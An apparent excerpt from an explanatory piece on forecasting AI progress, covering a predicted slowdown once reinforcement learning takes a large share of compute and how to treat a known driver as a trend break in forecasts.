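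*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts a slowdown from another cause, with growth returning to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Spending on a new training method can grow faster than total spending only while its share is small. If total compute grew fourfold each year and reinforcement learning compute tenfold, reinforcement learning's share would rise from 5% to 50% in about two and a half years, and soon afterwards its compute could grow no faster than the total. METR's findings at Anthropic show no such slowdown by October 2026, but the predicted period runs through 2027.

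A forecaster can include a known driver in a model of random breaks by representing it as a separate break with its own date and probability. For example, a 50% chance that the ECI's slope of 15.5 points a year halves two years from now lowers the average three-year forecast by 3.9 points. Leaving random breaks aside, the outcome would be either 7.8 points lower or unchanged.
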